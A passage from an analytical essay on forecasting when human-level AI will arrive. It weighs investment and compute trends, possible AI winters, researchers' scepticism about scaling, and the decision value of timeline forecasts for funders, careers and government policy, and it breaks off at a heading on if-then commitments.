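The ratings don't measure how accurately a signal predicts dates. The high rating for the direction of forecasts also seems generous, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all follow the same news and can all be wrong together. The forecasts have also moved unevenly. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus users in 2020 expected AGI around 2070. If Anyone Builds It reports that in 2023 they expected it in 2033. In early 2026 the date was still about 2033.

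Computing power and investment are better evidence because they help to cause progress. The computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Investment has risen too. The market research firm TrendForce tracks nine large American and Chinese cloud companies, whose capital spending goes increasingly to AI. In May 2026 it forecast that they would spend $830 billion that year, 79% more than in 2025, after earlier forecasting growth of 61% (Evertiq, *AI boom pushes hyperscaler CapEx towards USD 830 billion in 2026*, 2026). By October it expected growth of 106%, to $957 billion, and spending of more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). TrendForce was right that spending would rise quickly, but it far underestimated the increase, even for a year that had already begun.

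Some of this money covers higher equipment prices rather than extra computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Microsoft alone put the cost of pricier components at about $25 billion.

Investment is much less useful as evidence of what companies know. Sarma and colleagues warn that the biggest investors are often the companies that predict AGI soonest, so their spending doesn't independently confirm their predictions. A company may also invest because it fears falling behind a competitor, whatever it believes about when AGI will arrive.

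### Winters and shortages

AI has lost its funding and prestige before. AAAI blames these "AI winters" on researchers who promised too much, and company leaders have recently failed to keep several promises on time. Sarma and colleagues think another winter is plausible. It could begin with a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or new regulation.

MIRI replies that the situation now is very unlike the 1980s because far more money and people are involved. The most ambitious project of that boom, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. The nine cloud companies will spend about 1,900 times as much in 2026 alone. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because it compares the construction budgets of whole companies with the funding of one research project and ignores inflation. Paying customers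 are a better reason to expect the effort to last. The economist Jessica Wachter makes this point in Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026), citing the growing revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Even a long AI winter would weaken the argument only somewhat. If the yearly chance of human-level AI arriving were 5%, but fell to zero for 15 of the next 50 years, the probability of arrival within 50 years would drop from 92% to 83%. With a yearly chance of 2%, the same winter would lower the probability from 64% to 51%.

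Money is probably the nearest limit. Saxena (2026) reports in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* that a research firm expects Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate in cash over that period. They would have to borrow the difference or draw on savings, and lenders could lose patience. The financial historian John Turner points out that society can benefit from a bubble even when investors lose, as it did from nineteenth-century railways. Data centres may be less durable than railways, since their buildings and power lines will last but their chips will soon be out of date.

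Electricity is another constraint, because a single site can already draw more than a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor. If training compute kept growing four- to sixfold a year, it would be 1,000 to 8,000 times larger after five years. Companies can't build power stations nearly that fast, and more efficient chips will make up only part of the difference. But when growth slows, developers will still have more compute than ever, and they can keep improving their methods. A shortage of electricity would probably delay human-level AI without preventing it.

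Developers may also run out of good text. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that sometime between 2026 and 2032, language models will have used all the high-quality public text written by people. That period has begun, with little sign of trouble so far. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell unusually fast in 2026, and models can learn by practising tasks whose answers software can check. Such practice is harder to arrange for work that depends on judgement, where METR found the models weaker, so a shortage of human examples could still matter there.

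### Researchers' doubts about scaling

The AAAI report included a survey of 475 people, and 76% of those who answered the question thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses the report found in AI systems. They were poor at long-term planning, could not keep learning after training, and had nothing like a person's memory of past events. They also struggled with cause and effect and with the physical world.

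About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a fifth were students, and only 19% worked in corporate research, where the largest models are built. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. For example, only 31% answered the questions on AI with bodies, and just over 55% answered the ones on reasoning. The 76% figure may therefore be based on answers from far fewer than 475 people, and from those most interested in AGI.

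The survey is also old for this field, since it closed by March 2025, before most of the recent surprises on benchmarks and in mathematics. Most respondents (62%) thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic, meaning that they follow explicit rules of logic instead of learning patterns from data. Language models have since made mathematical discoveries that few experts expected, although they often relied on symbolic software to check their proofs.

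Still, the AAAI result is a serious objection to anyone who expects AGI from larger models alone. It is a much weaker objection to MIRI's argument, which allows for new methods. A researcher can consistently believe that AGI requires a breakthrough and that the breakthrough is coming soon, as some respondents to the 2026 Cybernews poll apparently did. The AAAI figure does not address whether researchers will find a working method within, say, 50 years, which is the question that would have tested MIRI's argument.

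### A deliberate halt

All of this depends on people continuing to try to build human-level AI. If governments banned the development of more capable AI and enforced the ban, the yearly chance of success could fall close to zero while it lasted. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that human-level AI will arrive if nobody stops it. They can't regard it as inevitable, because they want governments to impose such a ban.

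A ban in one country would probably not be enough to stop progress. Four of the nine companies in TrendForce's figures are Chinese, and developers elsewhere could continue with less computing power. Many researchers would also resist. In the AAAI survey, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, though 82% thought the public should control any AGI that private companies develop. A forecaster who considers a lasting international halt 20% likely should reduce the long-run probabilities accordingly, just as they should for the chance that no method works.

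### Whether the prediction could fail

Critics can fairly object that a prediction without a date can never be proved wrong. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2100, someone who said only that it was coming can still say so. Adding a minimum yearly chance makes the claim testable in principle, but the test is slow if that chance is low. At 2% a year, there is a 36% chance of waiting more than 50 years, so a wait that long would be little evidence against the claim. The chance of still not having human-level AI would fall below 5% only after about 150 years, compared with about 14 years if the claimed chance were 20% a year.

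MIRI goes further than predicting progress without a date, and says it would be surprised if AI smarter than people were still more than 20 years away. If "surprised" means a chance of 10% or less, the yearly chance of such AI arriving must average at least 11%. At a yearly chance of 2%, a wait of more than 20 years would be 67% likely, so it wouldn't be surprising. The four premises may justify a yearly chance of 2%, but not 11%. MIRI acknowledges that it has no formal method for calculating a year and is guessing from how much AI has improved.

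Confidence about progress can also be tested over shorter periods. At a conference, Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers who thought AGI was very far off to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a high score on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. Yudkowsky took their hesitation as a sign that the panel's confidence did not come from any model of progress. People who expect steady progress should answer the reverse question by naming the most impressive thing they are confident AI *will* do within two years. If they had no answer, or if their answers kept failing, their general confidence would deserve less trust.

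Sarma and colleagues suggest watching what happens when a single training run costs $10 billion or more. If the resulting models were still unreliable on unfamiliar problems, long chains of reasoning, and questions of cause and effect, that would be evidence against scaling. It would weaken the broader argument only if the alternatives also failed. For example, if AI in 2035 still could not learn continuously or plan far ahead, despite ten years of well-funded attempts by different methods, there would be much less reason to expect researchers to keep overcoming obstacles. A lasting drop in spending and in the number of researchers would undermine the premise that effort will continue. If both happened, a yearly chance of human-level AI well below 2% would become believable, and it might prove as distant as fusion power has.

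## Whether a better date would change decisions

Several people who work on AI policy think that even an accurate forecast of when human-level AI will arrive would rarely help someone who already expects it decide what to do. A forecast helps with a decision only if some possible result would change it, and they think few results would.

### The same work at any plausible date

Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that the world needed better risk assessment for AI systems, more coordination between developers, competent people in companies and governments, and serious regulation, all as quickly as possible. He thought these needs didn't depend much on whether AGI was ten years away or thirty.

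Brundage drew partly on his own experience. In 2020 he and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images over the next two years. They were right, but it didn't help them prepare very much. People still had to study each system once it existed and win over those who had ignored the forecasts. Brundage also thought forecasters had already done their most valuable work by showing that AGI this century was a serious possibility.

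Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more advanced AI. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), she argued that the risk of catastrophe had been plainly too high and too near for at least two years. She wrote that if every new forecast changes someone's plan, the plan is probably too fragile. She had seen people abandon projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. They were treating the median date as a deadline, although a project can do good every year before it peaks, and AI may well arrive after the median.

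David Manheim agreed in the comments on the post. He wrote that a country facing 90% unemployment or a threat to human survival needs the same policies whether it has five years or seven, though the politics may differ.

Brundage made an exception for extremes, such as one year versus a hundred. That exception was minor in 2022, but it now covers much of the disagreement over dates. Lifland and his colleagues see about an even chance of AI as good as top human experts before 2028 if nobody slows development, while the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put full automation of labour at 2098. These are forecasts of different events, but someone who believes the first is unlikely to make the same plans as someone who believes the second.

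Brundage also said he would reconsider if someone showed him realistic cases in which different dates led to different policies. A commenter called tlevin offered several candidates in reply to Elmore:

- whether the current American administration will make the most important decisions about AI
- whether the people making them will remember what anyone said in 2025
- whether a student should take a job now or spend years gaining expertise
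- whether philanthropists should spend their money now or later
- whether the most powerful systems will resemble today's closely enough for current safety research to apply

The first item can easily be put into numbers. Another commenter, OscarD, pointed out that someone choosing which American party to specialise in influencing should lean towards the Republicans if transformative AI is likely before January 2029. After that, either party might hold the presidency. If each has an even chance, and the specialist would be twice as effective with Democrats, working with Republicans is still the better choice when the chance of arrival before January 2029 is above one in three. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gave 28% for the current presidential term, which favours working with Democrats. His group's November forecast of 35–65% before 2028 favours working with Republicans.

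Sarma and colleagues say the difference between 2027 and 2030 has "limited operational consequence". That is reasonable for a government agency that needs the same technical staff either way, but wrong for the political specialist, because an election falls between the two dates.

### What the information is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much learning it before a decision is expected to improve the outcome. Suppose a funder must choose between two projects. A long programme yields a benefit of 10 if AI comes late and 0 if it comes early, before the programme is finished. A short project yields 4 either way. If *p* is the chance that AI comes late, the long programme yields 10*p* on average, so it is the better choice whenever *p* is above 40%. Raising the funder's estimate of *p* from 55% to 70% is a large change of belief, but the long programme is the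 better choice at both values.

At 60%, the programme is worth 6 on average. If the funder could learn the answer before choosing, they would pick the programme when AI was going to be late and the short project when it was going to be early:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6

Knowing the answer is therefore worth 7.6 − 6, or 1.6. It would be worth 2.4 to a funder at 40%, who has no reason to prefer one project over another, and only 0.2 to one who is 95% sure that AI will be late.

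No real study could reveal the answer. A very good one might have a 60% chance of raising the funder's probability from 60% to 80% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 30%. The funder would switch to the short project only if the probability fell to 30%, and the study would be worth 0.4. A weaker study that moved the probability to either 75% or 45% would be worth nothing, because the funder would choose the programme either way.

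A third project might be worth 9 if AI comes late and 3.5 if it comes early. If the chance of late AI is 60%, this project is worth 6.8 on average, more than either of the others, and it remains the best choice as long as that chance is between about 9% and 78%.

| Information available to a funder at 60% | Value with two projects | Value with three projects |
|---|---|---|
| The answer itself | 1.6 | 0.8 |
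| A study that moves 60% to 80% or 30% | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| A study that moves 60% to 75% or 45% | 0 | 0 |

The third project is what Elmore means by a plan that is robust to timelines. If a funder has one, better forecasts lose most of their value, and the time spent on forecasting is better spent looking for similar projects. But Elmore and Brundage mostly assume that such plans exist, and in some fields they may not. Even where they do, a better forecast can be worth its cost when the stakes are high. If each unit in the example stood for a billion dollars of benefit, the good study would still be worth $60 million to a funder with all three projects, far more than most forecasting research costs.

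### When long forecasts became short

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, cares less about the date for a different reason. In Toner (2025), *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, she recalls that in 2016 one writer needed 8,500 words to defend a chance of just over 10% that advanced AI would arrive by 2036. People with short timelines thought it might come within 10 or 20 years and wanted to start preparing, since it could take decades to do the safety research, agree internationally on which systems were too dangerous to build, and protect AI companies from theft. People with long timelines saw no sign that it would come within 30 years and preferred to work on present problems such as bias and surveillance.

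Toner thinks this was a sensible argument to have at the time. But many people who now say their timelines are long expect human-level AI within a period that would once have counted as short. Erdil's date of 2045, for instance, is late by the standards of the current debate, and it is 19 years away. If the preparations take 20 years, someone who believes Erdil should already have started.

This is a strong argument for starting, and a better date is unlikely to overturn it, but the argument is much less helpful for deciding what to do first. A government that expects Erdil's date could train a generation of specialists before writing detailed rules, but one that expects AI in 2028 would have to use the specialists it has. Some forecasts also remain long. LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance that most of the panel would not recognise AGI before 2100, so someone could accept that panel's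 view and still reasonably put some effort into problems that AI won't affect for decades.

### Careers

A career decision can depend heavily on the date, especially when someone must give up years of work now to be more effective later. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) gives the example of a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree makes the graduate 40% more effective in each year until the end of 2036, after which the rest of their experience matters more.

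For someone who treats a median of late 2033 as a deadline, getting the degree and skipping it are equally valuable, because seven years of work without it are worth 7 and five years with it are worth 5 × 1.4 = 7. tlevin considers this the wrong calculation, because people will make important decisions about AI both before and after it reaches any particular level. He estimates when those decisions will come and uses that distribution in place of the arrival date. Based on estimates from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, he puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later.

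The degree is worthwhile if the extra effectiveness outweighs the two missed years:

0.4 × (importance from 2029 to 2036) > importance before 2029

With Greenblatt's figures, the left side is 18% and the right side is 15%, so the student should take the degree. But tlevin then adjusts for how much difference one person can make in each period. If AI comes soon, few people will be working on the problem, and they will know which companies and politicians matter. Compared with work between 2029 and 2036, he therefore counts earlier work three times as heavily and later work a third as heavily. The period before 2029 then has 44% of the weight, and 2029 to 2036 has 43%. That makes the left side 17% and the right side 44%, so the degree is a clear mistake.

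The factor of three is the weakest number in the calculation. tlevin took it from answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 survey and says it may be totally wrong. With Greenblatt's dates, any factor above 1.2 reverses the decision, so the student might learn more from studying how much early work matters than from another forecast.

Without the adjustment, a small change in dates also reverses the decision. If 19% of the importance fell before 2029 instead of 15%, with the extra four points coming from the years after 2036, the degree would no longer be worthwhile. But the student would lose little by choosing wrongly. If skipping the degree is worth 100, taking it is worth 103 at 15% and 99 at 19%. When a small change in a forecast reverses a choice, the options are usually close in value, so the choice is seldom worth much research.

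Ord makes a related point about long projects in an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). The chance that AI comes before a five-year project is finished might cut the project's expected value by a fifth or even half. A project that loses half its value is still the right choice if it would otherwise do more than twice as much good as the alternative, and Ord thinks some would do 10 or 100 times as much. He suspects that people avoid such projects because they imagine feeling foolish if AI makes years of their work useless. Regretting the outcome wouldn't mean the decision was wrong when they made it.

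Todd gave similar advice in a comment on Elmore's post. He thought many people should spend years building skills and organisations, since this could make them about ten times as influential. He also thought nobody should adjust their plans month by month, but that forecasts had moved so much between 2022 and 2024 that many people needed to check whether their plans still made sense.

### Grants and research agendas

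When funders should spend and what they should spend on both depend on when human-level AI will arrive. In a simple model of the first choice, a foundation's money grows by 5% a year, and the foundation can no longer influence how AI turns out once human-level AI arrives. Waiting a year is worthwhile only if 1.05 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 1, where *p* is the chance of arrival during that year. The break-even point is 4.8% a year, which corresponds to a median wait of 14 years if the chance stays constant. A foundation that expects AI around 2050 should therefore keep its money invested, and one that expects it around 2030 should spend. Moving the second foundation's date to 2029 or 2032 would not change its decision.

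Real foundations also have to consider whether they will find better projects later and how much money a field can absorb at once. Still, judging by the model, funders need to know roughly which decade to expect, and gain much less from knowing the year. Brundage accepted that very large grants could be an exception to his general view. If a grant is useful only when AGI comes within ten years, a funder who doubles their estimate of that chance should be willing to pay twice as much. This could decide whether a foundation goes ahead with a project that could use up most of its money, such as backing one AI company.

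Grants that have nothing to do with AI may also depend on the date. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* compares the situation to the 2024 US election, when Donald Trump had about an even chance of winning but funders in global health and climate had not planned properly for his victory. By the same reasoning, a funder who thinks transformative AI has a 25–60% chance of arriving within five years should already be asking how it would affect their field.

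How much a better date matters to a funder depends on when a grant pays off. Suppose AGI has a constant yearly chance of arriving and would make a project's results obsolete. With a median wait of 20 years, a technology that takes 30 years to develop has a 35% chance of being useful. With a median wait of ten years, the chance is about 13%. For a vaccination campaign that takes one year, the figures are 97% and 93%. A funder choosing between the technology and the campaign should therefore care a good deal about the date, but can ignore it when choosing between two such campaigns.

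The date also matters to technical research on AI safety, for another reason. If human-level AI arrives in two years, it will probably resemble current models, and methods that work on those models may carry over. If it arrives in 20 years, developers may have changed the design several times. tlevin therefore argues that research aimed at late arrival is at a disadvantage, because researchers have to guess what the systems will look like. People who expect human-level AI soon have good reason to study today's models. Expecting a long wait is a reason to work on questions that would arise under any design, such as how to check a system's behaviour when its abilities exceed the checker's.

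### Laws and campaigns

Sarma and colleagues sort government policies by how much they depend on the date. The policies that depend on it least are building technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination, which they recommend whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. The policies that depend on it most are strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense only if it is coming soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which makes sense only if it isn't. They want governments to keep supporting domestic research whatever the date, because research programmes and training take years to produce results and suffer when governments stop and start them.

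A government can wait for actual job losses before spending more on unemployment insurance and retraining, but it needs years to pass the laws and build the systems. So even a policy that responds to events depends on a rough forecast of how much time there is to prepare it.

Governments can do harm by acting too late or too early. If transformative AI arrives before a government is ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and everyone will see the failure. If the government regulates too early or badly, the harm is harder to notice. Small companies may give up because they can't afford to comply, and nobody can count the research that people never started. Sarma and colleagues warn that the usual argument for early action, that it is better to be over-prepared, could justify almost any amount of precaution.

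The table sorts the decisions discussed so far. The ratings are rough, and a different alternative could change any of them.

| Decision | Sensitivity to the date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Build government capacity to test AI | Low | Useful now and at any later date |
| Choose between two one-year health projects | Low | Both probably pay off before AGI |
| Take a two-year degree | High, but often a close call | Two lost years against later effectiveness |
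| Invest or spend a foundation's money | High between decades, low between years | Growth competes with the chance of being too late |
| Fund a 30-year technology | High | AGI may make it obsolete |
| Study the safety of current models | Medium to high | Later systems may differ |
| Impose strict safety rules now | High | Early rules have hidden costs if AI comes late |

Elmore proposes an indefinite pause in the development of more advanced AI. She considers this proposal unusually robust because it doesn't depend on the exact level AI has reached. A commenter, calebp, disagreed because he thought campaigners for a pause need to know whether frightening accidents will come before it is too late to act, and how quickly to use their money and their volunteers' energy.

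Another commenter raised Carl Shulman's argument that campaigners who push for a pause too early may ruin their chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest and a pause would do the most good. Shulman writes about the future of AI. Elmore replied that nobody can time a campaign so precisely. She thought people who have already heard of the idea will be more open to it when something goes wrong. The disagreement depends on whether campaigning uses up political influence, as her critics' position requires, or builds it. That question largely determines whether a pause campaign needs a date, and better AI forecasts would not settle it.

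### Forecasts without a choice attached

Even a decision that depends on the date may not depend on the numbers forecasters publish. The forecaster Nuño Sempere argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) that forecasts are most valuable when someone commissions them for a particular decision. Someone thinking of starting a company, for example, could ask how often new companies succeed, how their friends' companies have done, and what would have to go right for their own. An AI tournament on Metaculus, by contrast, asked how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030 and what share of the American economy software would make up. The answers might improve someone's general understanding of AI, but it is hard to name a decision that depends on them.

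Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts partly because an official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether they could do anything to change that chance. The researchers recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how the expected date would move under different investment or diplomatic policies.

Some forecasters now give donors estimates they can use without predicting when AGI will arrive. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) covers 18 proposals for AI safety projects that were seeking money in July 2026. For each one, the forecasters estimated how likely concrete outcomes were if a donor gave nothing, part of the sum requested, or all of it. For Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI models, success meant that a leading AI company or a government safety institute documented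 its use of those tools in an official evaluation. A donor can compare the probability of success with and without the gift, and the forecast for no gift already allows for other donors stepping in. The forecasts left out projects whose success is hard to define, such as shared workspaces and public-awareness campaigns.

Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a funded project without the money. Sempere describes the same difficulty for disasters. If a forecast of high risk leads people to prevent the disaster, the forecast will look wrong. The forecaster could instead estimate the risk if nobody takes precautions, but if people do take them, that estimate can't be checked. He also suspects that questions tied closely to decisions are often worse for forecasting tournaments, which need clear and simple outcomes. Even so, he concludes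 that forecasting does reasonably well compared with the alternatives. Scenario planning, for example, may assume even more about the future and give people fewer ways to notice that they are wrong.

### Whether AGI calls for any particular action

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think forecasters have chosen the wrong event to predict. *AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone could see when the bomb worked, and it affected the world at once. They expect no such moment for AGI, because no level of ability has special significance and businesses will take decades to reorganise around AI, as they did with electricity and computers. If a company announced AGI tomorrow, they argue, other businesses, regulators and safety researchers would have no reason to change their plans.

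One contract did attach consequences to an announcement of AGI. According to *Why there is no AGI*, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft allowed OpenAI's board to declare that it had achieved AGI and then withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology. In April 2026 the companies replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AGI is too vague to act on, since two companies with billions of dollars at stake chose to rely on a fixed date instead.

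Their argument is weaker for more specific events. Sarma and colleagues point out that a model able to help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, even if no company sells it yet. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses would not protect anyone from a single group that used it. Governments therefore have a reason to care when that ability arrives, whatever they think of the term AGI.

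Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar exception for AI that speeds up its own development. They admit they could be wrong about it, and that it could have sudden effects even if most of the economy changes slowly, so they want early warning. METR's November 2026 findings at Anthropic make this exception much more important than it seemed in 2025. The *AI 2027* forecasters now forecast when AI will be able to do AI research, which is more useful than a date for AGI to anyone with this concern.

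The case for some policies that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose depends less on when advanced AI arrives than on how quickly its effects follow. They agree with supporters of American chip export controls, for example, that the controls delay China by only a few months. That delay could matter a great deal if AI can rapidly improve itself, but it hardly matters if AI takes decades to spread through an economy. Even with an accurate date for AGI, a government wouldn't know which of these to expect.

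### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts of AI may affect how quickly it develops. Sarma and colleagues compare them with Moore's law, which began as an observation about how quickly engineers were fitting more components onto chips. The industry then used it as a schedule, and companies believed they would fall behind if they failed to keep up. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An early forecast date for AGI could similarly speed up progress by attracting money and talented people, and a late one could slow it by keeping them away.

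Warnings may have this effect too. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop the development of AGI, had done more to accelerate it than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Sempere, who quotes the remark, notes that Altman may have meant it to hurt. It is also one person's account of what influenced him, and nobody can tell how quickly others would have started similar companies. But someone persuaded of AGI's importance could plausibly decide to build it.

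Commenting on Elmore's post, titotal asked why people concerned about safety try to convince the public that timelines are short, and gave the example of an investor, who would then have an obvious reason to buy shares in AI companies. There is less risk of this now than in 2015, because the companies advertise early dates themselves. As tlevin replied to Elmore, formal models sometimes give later dates than people hear from the companies or at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area, so publishing these models could reduce the excitement.

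Forecasts can also mislead people about present policy. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI is distorting many debates about AI's effects on society and makes the industry's current direction seem inevitable. To people who expect AGI to transform everything soon, a dispute about surveillance or working conditions can look trivial. Elmore thinks early dates frighten newcomers without helping them act, and tempt everyone else to quibble over the forecast instead of facing the danger. But tlevin thinks a specific forecast can help people overcome a vague sense that nothing can be done.

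All these effects depend on how people present a forecast as well as what it says. They are good reasons to publish the full range of dates and the conditions attached to them, but weaker reasons to stop forecasting. If researchers without a product to sell stopped publishing dates, the public would still hear company executives' dates.

### Acting on a flawed model

Forecasts already influence what people do. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* ends by objecting to "people taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them", which titotal had seen happen with *AI 2027*. titotal drew six curves that could each be said to fit the time-horizon data, and they put superhuman programming anywhere from less than a year away to ten years away to never. titotal thinks any plan that relies on choosing the right curve is doomed, and that people should look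 for plans that can survive extreme uncertainty and avoid actions that would backfire badly if they were wrong.

Lifland replied that the model was still the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let others see and correct the reasoning. Ben West asked what people should use instead. He didn't see how anyone was supposed to decide if no model had the strong evidence titotal wanted. Gregory Lewis answered that people could consider many models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and give very little weight to this one.

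A sympathetic reader of the critique objected that people who keep the same job, savings and plans are also relying on a forecast, usually the unstated one that the next 20 years will resemble the last 20. Most people have done almost nothing about AI, so the reader thought under-reaction was a bigger problem than over-reaction. The reader also doubted that any AI policy plan could suit every date, because what is politically possible in the next few years may be very different from what is possible over several decades.

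Both sides are partly right, and which one is right about a given decision depends on what it would cost to be wrong. Suppose that preparing for early AI gains *B* if it comes early and costs *C* if it doesn't. Preparing is worthwhile when:

chance of early arrival > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If the possible gain from acting is nine times the possible loss, acting is worthwhile when the chance of human-level AI by a given date is above 10%. A crude model may be able to show that, even if it can't distinguish 20% from 40%. If the gain and loss are equal, the chance must be above 50%, and none of the models in earlier sections is reliable enough to show that it is 55% rather than 45%.

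A student who takes a year off to work on AI safety can usually go back, so *C* is small. Spending all one's savings is much harder to undo. Delaying having children, which the sympathetic reader considered a reasonable precaution, can also be irreversible. The same test applies to larger decisions. A commenter called Arepo thought *AI 2027* made a reasonable case for not dismissing early AI out of hand, but a much less defensible one for moving a large share of the world's charitable spending towards it. Arepo also feared that others would use the scenario to justify a more hostile policy towards China, raising the risk of a war that seemed to Arepo more likely in the next decade than an AI takeover.

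Events since June 2025 have fit the scenario better than they have fit the views of many of its critics. Progress has run at perhaps 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and there are signs that AI is speeding up AI research. This is a reason to take early dates more seriously, but it doesn't fix the model that titotal criticised, which its authors have since replaced. Someone who changed careers in 2025 because of that model may have made a good decision, even though the model was a poor basis for it.

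## Planning when the date is unknown

People who don't trust any single date for human-level AI can still plan for it. They can divide their efforts between preparing for early arrival and for late arrival, choose actions that are useful either way, agree in advance to act if a particular event occurs, or act now because a clear warning may never come. Each approach depends on assumptions about how much warning there will be and which mistakes people can undo.

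### Hedging between early and late arrival

Ord recommends planning for the whole range of credible dates. His own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. In his essay for Forethought, he argues that anyone with a much narrower range must assume that many equally well-informed people are wrong. He also warns officials against misusing the uncertainty by picking whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He warns them against waiting for the experts to agree as well, because that probably won't happen until AI is already transforming the world and only crude responses are left.

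Hedging means putting more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. Suppose a funder gives early arrival a 20% chance and thinks money spent preparing for it does twice as much good as money spent preparing for late arrival. One simple rule divides the budget in proportion to probability times effectiveness. That gives 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for late arrival, so early arrival gets a third of the money instead of a fifth. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge more. He suspects that people who already specialise in AI risk may have hedged too much and neglected projects that take years to produce results.

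Ord uses the example of a book that takes about five years to have a real effect, counting planning, writing, the wait for publication and at least a year for people to read it. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time. If the book would otherwise be worth 100, and early AI would make it useless, its expected value is 0.8 × 100 = 80. On Ord's figures, a ten-year project would keep roughly 60% of its value.

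This calculation leaves out an advantage of quick projects. Few people work on AI safety now compared with the number who probably will later, so Ord thinks each person's work counts for more today. If that made a quick project worth a third more, one normally worth 60 would match the book. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after both adjustments.

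He supports the case for slow work with projects he knows well. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. But these successes were chosen in hindsight, and they began when most people expected a longer wait for advanced AI. The argument also depends on the one-in-five chance. Lifland and his colleagues put the chance that AI as good as top human experts will arrive before 2028 at roughly even. If they are right, and such AI would make a book useless, a book begun now would lose about half its expected value to the risk of the next 13 months alone.

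Preparing for one date can also do harm if transformative AI arrives at another. Ord's example is the American controls on chip exports to China, which officials designed with short timelines in mind. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry and may have overtaken its rivals. People who keep warning that AI is about to transform the world may also have lost their credibility by then. Hedging therefore suits budgets and careers better than laws, because money and time can be divided among several possible dates more easily than a ban can.

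### Policies that are useful on any date

A government can instead start with the policies that Sarma and colleagues consider worthwhile whenever advanced AI arrives, such as building technical expertise and the ability to test AI. These would still help if advanced AI came from a design nobody has thought of yet, because officials could use them to assess whatever developers built. When officials choose a policy that depends on a date, such as strict near-term safety rules, they should say which date they are assuming and when they will reconsider.

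Sarma and colleagues also want security measures to be set before a model is sold, based on what it can do in tests. They would plan these measures around the earlier plausible dates, because an unnecessary testing centre does much less harm than a dangerous surprise. The same reasoning doesn't apply to strict rules, which can do hidden damage if they come too early. Such rules could drive out small companies, concentrate power in a few laboratories by making it harder to publish models openly, or even stop defenders from using current AI tools against hackers.

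Policies that would work for most arrival dates may still fail if human-level AI arrives very early. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their recommended preparations would not be ready if it arrived as soon as some company leaders expect. Retraining might not help either if AI took over many kinds of office work at once, since there might be no comparable jobs to retrain for. Governments that can recognise a dangerous model also need the power to act against it.

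### The Collingridge dilemma

Early rules may be wrong, but waiting for better evidence is also risky because late rules may be useless. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time they understand the effects, businesses and households depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

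AI has both halves of this problem. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Karnofsky concedes that people may be preparing for the wrong risks, and that the most important ones may be risks nobody has thought of. But over a billion people already use chatbots, and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Some steps are already irreversible. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can't take them back.

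Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct. Another way to ease the dilemma is to agree on a response early, before agreement becomes difficult, but carry it out only when evidence of danger appears.

### If-then commitments

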